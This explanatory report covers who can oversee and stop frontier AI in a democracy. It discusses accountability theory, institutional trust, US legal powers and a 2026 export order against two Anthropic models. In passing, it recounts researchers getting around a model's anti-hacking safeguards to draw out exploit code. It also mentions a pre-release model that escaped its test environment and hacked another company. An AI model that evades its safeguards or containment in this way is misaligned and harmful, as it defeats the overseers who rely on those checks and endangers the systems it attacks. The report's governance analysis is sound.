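# Who oversees and can stop AI development in a democracy, and how trust in institutions affects public support for governing it

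## What oversight, accountability and institutional trust mean

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering medical questions or searching computer code for security flaws. In democratic oversight of frontier AI, voters try to find out what the developers of these models are doing, judge it and impose consequences. They do this through the people they elect and the agencies those people set up. The most drastic consequence is a stop order, a binding government order to suspend the training, release or use of a model, or access to it.

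In late 2026, companies still make most of the decisions to train and release AI models. President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for federal vetting of the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release, but the order described developers' participation as voluntary, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Officials can still influence companies without a binding rule. In June, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol model to government-approved customers at the administration's request.

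### Where a government can stop AI

"Stopping AI" can mean at least six different things: denying a developer the large numbers of specialised chips it needs, blocking the data centre that would house them, halting a training run, preventing staff from using the finished model inside the company, preventing its public release, or restricting access after release. During a training run, the chips adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model does. Staff can use the finished model before its release, and the company can still choose who gets access afterwards.

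| Stopping point | What an order there prevents | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | The buyer adding computing power | Work on chips the buyer already has |
| Data centre construction | Larger training runs later | Work in existing data centres |
| Training | New models and more capable versions | Use of every model that already exists |
| Use inside the company | Staff working with the model, including on AI research | Storage of the weights, which a thief could copy |
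| Public release | Use by customers | Training, and use inside the company |
| Access by particular users | Use by the groups the order names | Everyone else's use, and all development |

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, divide the capacities an authority might need into three kinds: restricting training, restricting inference (running a finished model), and restricting post-training (the further training that refines a model after the main run). Once a dangerous model exists, limiting training does much less good, and the authority has to control who runs the model and who holds a copy.

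Stopping access to a model is quick and reversible, because the company keeps the model and can switch it back on. But because the company still has the model, stopping access does little about dangers that arise before release, such as theft of the weights or staff using the model to build a stronger successor. When the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company disabled both for all customers but kept its other models available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A ban on training would not immediately affect customers, since every existing model would still work. Neither kind of order can recover copies of a model if its developer has already published the weights.

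Some of these stops are technically easy. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or limiting a model to selected users. They give their lowest grade to monitoring consumer computers and to chips that report their own location or enforce limits on their own use. The grades are preliminary and assume a worldwide halt, which is far more demanding than an order to one company at a known address. The harder technology matters mainly when a developer is hiding its work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists open questions about such cases, including how an "Off Switch" would work if ordinary consumer hardware were enough for dangerous development, and how long an actor would need to carry out a prohibited activity in secret (the "breakout time").

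### The chain of delegation

The authority to stop an AI model is separate from the ability to do so, and in a democracy it starts with voters. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens describes how voters in a parliamentary system delegate power to representatives, representatives to a cabinet of ministers, and ministers to civil servants and more or less independent agencies. Accountability runs in the opposite direction, with officials answering to the minister, the minister to parliament, and members of parliament to voters at the next election. The United States has a second line of delegation because voters also choose a president. Both lines reach the agencies, since the president directs them and Congress writes their powers and budgets.

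AI companies are at the end of this chain, but their link differs from the others because nobody delegated the training of AI models to Anthropic or OpenAI. A minister can generally tell a department to stop what it is doing, but without a legal power to intervene, an agency can only ask a company to stop.

Each link needs certain knowledge and certain means:

- **Voters** need to know which officials held the relevant power and what they did with it. They also need a candidate who offers something different.
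- **Legislators** need to understand the technology well enough to write down which conduct triggers which power. They have to pass that law, pay for its enforcement and question the people who carry it out.
- **Executives and agencies** need information from inside the companies, often before release, and staff who can interpret it. They need the authority to issue an order and to penalise a company that ignores it.
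- **Companies** need to know what their own models can do and where every copy is. They have to be able to cut off access, halt a training run and keep the weights from leaking.

A failure at one link spreads to the others. If an agency cannot find out what a company is doing, its officials have nothing to tell legislators, and voters judge those legislators by guesswork. Failure can also start with voters, since a legislator who expects nobody to base their vote on AI has little reason to give the agency any powers.

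### Accountability

Bovens thinks people use "accountability" so loosely that it "resembles a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defines it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever receives the account, such as a minister, parliament, court or auditor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

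This definition excludes much of what is called accountability. A company that publishes its safety tests is being transparent, but no particular body has to read, question or judge them. Public consultation is also excluded, because it collects opinions before a decision and doesn't require anyone to justify that decision afterwards.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability must include the threat of consequences, and some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens includes it because he thinks that giving an account would otherwise be no different from supplying information without commitment. He counts bad publicity as a consequence. He also counts a finding by an ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints about public bodies) who has no power to punish, if parliament then puts pressure on the minister. An actor may also impose the obligation to explain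 itself voluntarily, as with a voluntary audit. A voluntary agreement to let a government test AI models could therefore meet his definition, depending on whether the company really feels bound to explain itself and whether a bad answer has consequences.

Timing is a more serious difficulty for AI. Bovens and the later *An Interactionist View of Accountability* both place accountability after the event, although both accept that actors behave differently when they expect to answer for something. That expectation may be enough for ordinary misconduct, but it is weak protection against irreversible harm, so "oversight" here also includes powers to act beforehand.

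Bovens would class those earlier powers as control, which includes direct orders, laws and financial incentives. Issuing a stop order is therefore control, but it does not make anybody accountable. The official who signs the order is also an actor, and must explain it to a court or a legislature. A government could have a great deal of control over AI companies and hardly any accountability for how it uses it.

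Actors can also face too many forums. Bovens counts at least five kinds for public bodies: political, legal, administrative, professional and social. Each applies its own standards, and he calls this the problem of many eyes. For example, a legislature that thinks the law is too weak could be alarmed by a model release that a court finds lawful.

### The problem of many hands

Conversely, a forum may not know whom to question. Suppose criminals use a newly released model to break into a hospital's network. Engineers trained the model, a safety team tested it, and executives approved the release. A federal agency examined it and raised no objection, perhaps because the legislature had never given it the power to object. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980): when many officials contribute in many ways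 to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it.

Thompson argues in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that neither blaming individuals nor blaming the organisation works well on its own. A forum that blames only individuals punishes people who could not have prevented the outcome, or lets a leader "take responsibility" without facing any consequences. If it blames only the organisation, every member is equally guilty or equally excused.

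Thompson still thinks individual responsibility goes further than most people assume, and rejects two common excuses. One is "if I don't do it, someone else will", which is familiar among competing AI developers. If that excused one person, it would also excuse everyone who might take their place, and nobody would be responsible. The other is ignorance. Executives can be responsible even if they didn't foresee the exact mistake, as long as a competent person would have expected mistakes of that kind, for instance because staff had strong incentives to finish quickly. Describing the failure narrowly also helps to identify who is responsible. After the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, it was hard to name any individual as the cause of the environmental damage, but easier to find people responsible for neglecting the usual safety precautions.

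Even so, Thompson concedes that a forum can add up everyone's share of the blame and find that the total falls well short of the harm. Thompson's proposed remedy is "prospective design responsibility", which means appointing particular people in advance to watch how an organisation works and to change it, or recommend changes, before it fails. Blame is assigned for causing a harm, but people with this preventive role can neglect it even in a year when nothing goes wrong.

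Looking forward does not remove the need for blame, though. The commission that investigated the September 11, 2001 attacks chose not to single out individuals, and one of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson calls this an understandable political calculation with serious drawbacks, since a report that omits individual failures is a poor guide for the next person in the job.

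Overseers have to be both independent and knowledgeable, but these requirements conflict. Detailed knowledge of an organisation comes largely from having worked there and from friends who still do, so overseers who know more may be less independent. The conflict is likely to be acute in AI, because much of what an overseer needs to know exists only inside the companies. Thompson also admits the irony of addressing the problem of many hands by adding more people, though with clearer duties.

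### Trust, trustworthiness and support for the system

Very few voters can check any of this for themselves, so they rely on trust. Institutional trust is a person's expectation that an institution will act competently and in the public interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers have mostly studied trust between individuals. It also raises the possibility that people cannot make themselves trust without evidence. If that is right, a government cannot raise low trust by asking people to trust it more.

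Whether an institution deserves trust is separate from whether people trust it. In *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (2017), a briefing written with the banker Bardrick, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that it is foolish to aim simply for more trust. She gives the example of Bernie Madoff, the financier who took billions of dollars from people who trusted him. People need to place both trust and mistrust well, which means judging whether an institution is honest, competent and reliable in the specific matter at hand. An agency might be good at testing whether a model can write malicious software but bad at predicting how the model will affect employment, and a single rating of trust in the agency would not distinguish between these abilities.

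O'Neill does not think publication solves this. It gives institutions some incentive to meet the standards people expect of them, but readers often lack the time or expertise to assess what they find. For example, almost no voters can use a long technical report on a model's safety tests, even when it is public.

Low trust is therefore not in itself a problem to correct. A citizen who distrusts a regulator because its senior staff hope for jobs in the industry may be right, and in that case the remedy is to change the regulator.

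Trust in an institution also differs from support for the political system it belongs to. The political scientist David Easton drew the standard distinction between specific and diffuse support, and returned to it in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975). Specific support is for the people in office and what they do. Diffuse support is for the system's underlying rules and principles, and it tends to survive disappointment with any one government. Writing soon after Watergate, the scandal that forced President Nixon to resign, Easton wondered whether Americans were moving from distrust of particular presidents to distrust of all presidents. He thought such a change could be traumatic for a political system.

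Someone can distrust the current administration's handling of AI and still believe that an elected government should have the power to stop a dangerous model. Surveys can fail to capture this difference, because people may answer a question about trust in "the government" based on their feelings about whoever is in charge. Easton cites research by Jack Citrin and David Elkins which found that evaluations of current office-holders strongly influence measures of political trust.

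### Apathy, low salience and low efficacy

People may say nothing to their representatives about AI for different reasons, and apathy, a lack of interest or concern, is only one of them. An apathetic student might use a chatbot every day without ever wondering who controls it, and would not mind whether it was the government, the company or nobody.

Salience is how much an issue matters to someone compared with other issues, especially at an election. A nurse might sincerely tell a pollster that the government should be able to halt dangerous AI models, but vote based on hospital funding and rent because those issues matter more to them.

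Political efficacy is people's belief that they can understand politics and that officials respond to people like them. A retired machinist might consider AI one of the country's most important problems but never contact a member of Congress about it, because they think nobody reads the letters or that the subject is only for experts.

None of these three people calls their legislator, so the legislator's office cannot tell them apart. But the nurse might act if AI began to affect the hospital, and the machinist might if a letter got a real answer. Neither change would have much effect on the student, who would first have to start caring about the question.

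## What the US President and agencies can already order stopped

Congress has not passed a law for stopping AI models, so an official who wants to stop one has to use a law written for another purpose. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum from the Biden years, reviews these laws and concludes that together they do not create a licensing system for frontier AI. Officials can still use some of them to stop particular things. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one against two of the world's most capable models, which went offline for all users.

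| Power | Who decides | What triggers it | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | The President, or an agency acting for the President | A need of "national defense", which the Act defines broadly | In theory, a developer's chip supply or its training work |
| Export Control Reform Act | The Commerce Department | A security risk in sending a technology abroad or giving it to a foreign national | Transfers to foreign countries and foreign nationals |
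| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The President, usually acting through the Treasury | An emergency that the President declares over a threat from abroad | Dealings in which a foreigner has an interest |
| Chip export licences | The Commerce Department | Where the chips are going, or who will use them | Chip sales and data centres abroad |
| Federal contracts | The agency that is buying | A supplier that refuses the agency's terms or looks like a risk | The government's own use of a model |

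### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. Its first title lets the President make companies put certain contracts ahead of others. The government used this power to get masks and ventilators on its own schedule during the COVID-19 pandemic. The title also lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes two ways to use these powers to slow AI development. The Commerce Department could reserve scarce chips for developers that meet its licensing conditions, or it could order developers that don't meet them to put other work ahead of frontier models.

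Either would be unprecedented. No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War ended, and during the pandemic officials used the Defense Production Act to increase production, not to restrain it. Critics of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI objected that the Act is about production, not restriction. The memorandum calls that objection legally dubious, but Biden's order only demanded information, a much smaller imposition than ordering a company to stop work.

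President Biden's order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report on their training runs, the security of their model weights and the results of their safety tests. It relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the President obtain information from companies, by subpoena if necessary. Section 708 of the Act could help companies halt development voluntarily. Rival companies that agree to hold back a product risk antitrust suits, and this section protects them if the President has approved the agreement. They could use it to pause training or to agree on how quickly to make training runs larger.

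The Act also needs periodic renewal. The 2019 version ran only to September 2025, so any use of it now depends on what Congress has passed since.

### Export controls

Commerce acted in June under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the law through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and information with both civilian and military uses. An exporter may need a licence if the item is one of more than 3,000 on a control list, if the recipient is on a blacklist, or if the exporter has reason to suspect a forbidden use, such as building missiles. The regulations also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export", and it allows the government to restrict who may work on a project in an American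 office.

The Bureau can require a single company to get a licence for a particular export overnight by sending it a private notice called an "is informed" letter. The company may not make that export until it has the licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment about their trade with China, often before issuing a wider public rule.

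The regulations generally don't cover software that its developer has published without restrictions, so they cannot stop the spread of a model whose weights are already public. They also don't directly restrict an American using an American model in the United States.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is the basis for most US sanctions. The Treasury office that runs them has already restricted some cloud-based services under its Russia programme, so remote use of a model would fit more naturally under the Act than under the export regulations. However, an exemption called the Berman Amendment bars the President from using the Act to control "informational materials". According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an AI model and its answers arguably both qualify, so the President may be unable to use the Act to restrict them.

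There are practical obstacles too. The White House designed Executive Order 13873, an existing emergency order on information technology, to keep foreign adversaries' products out of the United States, so it is not a ready-made basis for limiting foreign access to American ones. The Treasury office also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

### Chips

Chip licences apply before anyone has trained a model. The Commerce Department can tighten or loosen them without a vote in Congress, and it did both in 2026. In January it stopped refusing licences by default for certain chips bound for China and Macau and began judging applications case by case (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

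In November the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its export controls on chips, because they do little if a Chinese developer can rent the same chips in another country. Under the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go into an overseas data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small fraction of what a frontier training run uses. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work across several sites.

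Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because Commerce thinks buyers there are more likely to pass them on. Companies with US headquarters can report their shipments instead of getting these licences.

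It is hard to say who decided this, a small case of the problem of many hands. Commerce issued the rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) A congressional committee that summoned Commerce officials to explain the rule would be questioning people who did not write it.

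### Federal contracts

An agency can set conditions on the AI it buys and choose another supplier if a company refuses them. This gives the agency influence over companies that want government money, but doesn't directly affect what they sell to anyone else. The limits of this power are also contested. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California held that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by calling it a supply chain risk. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon.

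### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, with strong safeguards against its use for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few vetted organisations, which used it to defend computer systems. Anthropic said the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

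Researchers at Amazon then found a way around those safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The researchers' findings reached the government. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

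At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence for any export or transfer of either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The order took effect immediately, and because Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone within hours. The National Security Agency, which had been using Mythos, was among the users affected, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

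The same power could have a much smaller effect next time, because a company that can verify nationality can comply with an identical letter and keep its American customers connected.

The order ended in stages. On 26 June a second letter allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. The letter also allowed Anthropic's own foreign employees to use the model. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier would also make Fable refuse more harmless programming requests.

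On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model. The standoff had lasted 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable was available again the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick said publicly that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic had promised, among other things, to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for the tests.

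In July, after the order had ended, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through a review by other departments and had not needed one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval. S&P Global (2026) reported that when a member asked whether the Bureau had done its own analysis of the models, Kessler said this was the job of another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kessler would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. The hearing was accountability in Bovens's sense, but the committee learned little about how the decision was made.

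### Whether access to a model is an export

The letter cited two sources of authority. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Bureau demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Both require an export, and it is not obvious what Anthropic has exported when Fable answers a question from someone in Toronto.

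The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers whether the controlled technology could be the weights, the answers, or access to the running model. The case is easiest to make for the weights, since anyone who has them and enough computing power can run their own copy. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable, so controlling them would affect only people with direct access to them, mainly Anthropic's foreign employees.

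A more inventive argument is that the models' answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information "necessary" for developing or using a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items. An answer that explained how to build such a tool might qualify, and Anthropic clearly does release answers to users. However, the Harvard Law Review essay points out that the letter named only the two models, not particular answers or the controlled items they would help to build. The government would also have to explain why the chance that a few answers might be dangerous justifies blocking all of them, including help with a cover letter.

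The remaining possible basis is access itself, but Commerce's own past positions weigh against it. The Bureau issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In a 2016 rule, it explained that merely having potential access to a technology is not a "release", because it does not reveal the underlying technology. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce authority over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Critics of the letter take this as a sign that Commerce did not already have that authority. I would not put much weight on that, since legislators also pass laws to remove doubt.

 

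The government's best argument starts from the purpose of the law. Regulators, not Congress, first decided that showing technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export, and Congress has appeared to accept that. By this argument, Commerce can also adapt the idea of a "release" to a technology that people use without ever holding a copy. A foreign intelligence service could use Fable's hacking skills without having its weights. Access can also give away more than individual answers, because a developer can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the replies, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this to its models.

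The regulations contain a precedent that counts against the distillation argument. They exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that if this possibility does not make object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model one either. The comparison is weaker if distillation is much easier than reverse engineering, but the government would have to show that.

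Even if access counts, the order was very broad for the rule it relied on. The rule concerns military intelligence services in specified countries, while the order applied to every foreign national. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear of diversion a factual basis, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington. It said the shutdown had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked the judge to set the order aside, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export statute and that Fable and its answers are informational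 materials.

A week later, Commerce withdrew the order that Legion wanted the court to strike down. Public coverage does not show whether the judge has dismissed the case or it is still pending. The government could argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Legion could reply that Commerce may do the same thing again, and quote Kessler, who told the House committee that companies now know the Bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

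### Security reasons and political motives

Lutnick's letter justified the order by the risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. The concern is serious because Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and Fable's safeguards kept Mythos's hacking abilities from the general public. An official who heard that someone had bypassed those safeguards might reasonably want to stop access first and investigate afterwards.

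Anthropic says the investigation found very little. In its tests, several less capable models identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Anthropic had an interest in these results, but outsiders can check the comparison because it names publicly available models. If the comparison is accurate, the order did not take the reported capability away from attackers, who could have switched to another model.

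Others suspected that a grudge against Anthropic lay behind the order. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw it out. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. But the administration lifted the order once Anthropic had added a safeguard and promised closer cooperation, and it also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Both facts fit a security motive better than a campaign against one company, though hostility may still have made officials quicker to act against Anthropic or less willing to negotiate first.

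The way Commerce acted makes this hard to settle. Its letter was private and, according to Anthropic, gave no specific details of the security concern. Commerce also published no standard for comparing Fable with its competitors. Just Security suggested that the department could end the speculation by explaining the threat, what a company must do to remove it, and whether other models were likely to face the same treatment. Rozenshtein thinks Congress has to fix the problem by creating a framework with meaningful standards and a defined process. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a similar system in which the government could block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism.

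### Whether any of these powers could halt training

Suppose officials learn that an American company is halfway through training a model in Texas, on chips it already owns, and they believe the finished model would be dangerous. Export controls give them little power to stop the training because nothing is leaving the country. They could send a letter barring the company's foreign employees from accessing the model's weights. This might slow the work at a laboratory that depends on foreign researchers, but citizens and permanent residents could continue. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could also shut out some of the people needed to fix the safety problem.

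The other foreign-facing powers have the same problem. Chip licences govern shipments abroad. Commerce never enforced a Biden-era control on exporting model weights, and the November rule also deleted it. Sanctions require a foreign interest in the transaction, and there may be none when a company trains its own model on its own chips. An agency could threaten to cancel the company's federal contracts, but the company could decide that the model is worth more.

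The Defense Production Act comes closest to giving the President the power to stop AI development. The President could try to order a company to use its data centre for other work for as long as a danger lasted. The Act's text is broad enough to allow the attempt, but *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* considers such an aggressive use unlikely, and the company would probably sue the same day. A judge would then have to decide whether a law for directing production also allows the President to prevent it.

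Officials could also ask a company to limit or withdraw a model. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, but by Sacks's account Anthropic turned down a request to fix or withdraw Fable, and the government then needed a legal order. The government has no established order it could use to stop a training run inside the United States. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, after a pre-release OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked another company.

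## Government review of new models by voluntary agreement

In 2026 federal officials reviewed new AI models before release and held back at least one, under agreements that no statute required companies to accept. Six companies also promised the President that they would police themselves, and Anthropic delayed its own training. These arrangements differ in who has to explain their conduct, to whom, and what happens if the explanation is poor.

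| Arrangement | Who explains | To whom | Consequence of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review under the June executive order | A developer that chooses to take part | The National Security Agency and other agencies | None in the order, though officials can turn to other laws |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | Administration officials | Presumably a longer wait for general release |
| White House Accord | The staff who run a company's safety controls | An auditor the company hires, and a committee of its board | Whatever the board decides |
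| Super Intelligence Force | Four senior officials | The President and the chief of staff | Loss of the President's confidence |
| Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic, by its own choice | The public | Bad publicity |

### The executive order of 2 June

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank critical of the administration, traces the order to April in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. That month, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities. In May, several large technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, agreed to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials publicly compared the oversight they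 had in mind to an "FDA for AI". The Food and Drug Administration must approve a new drug before a company can sell it, so the comparison implied a government veto. Both the draft order that followed in May and the final version ruled out mandatory licensing.

Trump planned to sign the draft on 21 May with technology executives present, but cancelled the event. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to PBS. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) adds that David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns. Trump signed a scaled-back version on 2 June without a ceremony.

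The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* tells agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of how well the model can hack. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and officials choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to fix their defences early. Public release may therefore come more than 30 days after the government first gets access.

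The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen would not be covered. The access period comes before release, and the order does not limit how a company's own staff use the model in the meantime. The order also contains no pass mark and no instructions for officials who find something alarming.

The executive order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". However, a later clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, and ten days after the signing the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. A developer that volunteers for review may therefore be giving officials evidence for a compulsory order against it. The developer also cannot use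 the executive order to protect itself, because it creates no rights enforceable in court.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had 60 days to work out the details. In early August they reportedly finished the framework but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information about it.

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to release it. They included groups that seldom agree about regulation, such as the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), accepts that officials may need to withhold some parts for security or confidentiality. It argues that the government still has a duty to disclose the standards, the requirements and how the process works. (ARI is Americans for Responsible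 Innovation, an advocacy group.)

The letter also argues that if only the largest companies have seen the framework, they can plan their releases around it, while smaller laboratories and developers of open models have to guess what is in it, and that the largest companies might shape the rules to suit themselves.

There is good reason to keep the NSA's tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do well on a published test, and an attacker could learn what the government considers dangerous. But this does not justify secrecy about which official makes the final decision, how long the official may take, or whether a company can ask for a second opinion. Congress needs those details to hold the reviewers accountable. Without them, a committee can still call officials to testify, but it would have no standard for judging their answers.

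### How GPT-5.6 reached the public

OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 before the framework existed. It showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch, and they asked it to start with a limited preview. On 26 June, two weeks after Commerce's order against Anthropic, OpenAI released the model to a small group of "trusted partners". The company said it had told the government which partners were taking part, but that statement doesn't make clear whether officials could remove any of them.

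OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" when he announced it, because the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. He said OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as possible. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch. The limited preview had lasted 12 days.

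OpenAI had to answer officials' questions, and a bad answer would probably have meant a longer delay, which is close to what Bovens means by accountability. The officials had much less to explain, because no statute set the tests the model had to pass or a deadline for their reply, and they had issued a request rather than an order. When Commerce shut off Fable, a customer could at least sue to have the department's letter set aside. A business that wanted GPT-5.6 on 26 June had no such letter to challenge, since OpenAI had agreed to wait.

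### Whether voluntary review amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has built a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. It concedes that no single step creates such a system, but says that together the steps let the administration decide what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it. It argues that companies comply because they saw what happened to Anthropic, and that the export order implicitly threatens the next company that refuses.

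The Center is more worried about favouritism. Because the rules are secret, officials could play favourites without breaking a published rule. For example, they could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. They could also hold back one company's model while letting a competitor in which the President's family had invested go ahead, or privately demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release. These cases are hypothetical, and the Center offers no evidence that any has occurred.

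The timing of GPT-5.6 supports the argument about pressure, and so does Altman's evident reluctance. But Google and Microsoft agreed to share their models in May, before Commerce had acted against anyone, so fear of an export order cannot explain all of the cooperation. Voluntary review also differs from a licensing law, which would make it illegal to release a model without permission. OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 lawfully on 26 June, and the government would then have needed a legal power to stop it. The dispute over Fable showed that it is doubtful whether export law provides one.

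This difference may not matter much to a company deciding whether to agree to a request. Customers lost access to Fable within hours of Commerce's letter, and a court might have taken months to decide whether the letter was lawful. "Licensing" fairly describes how the GPT-5.6 launch worked, but it may not describe every later launch.

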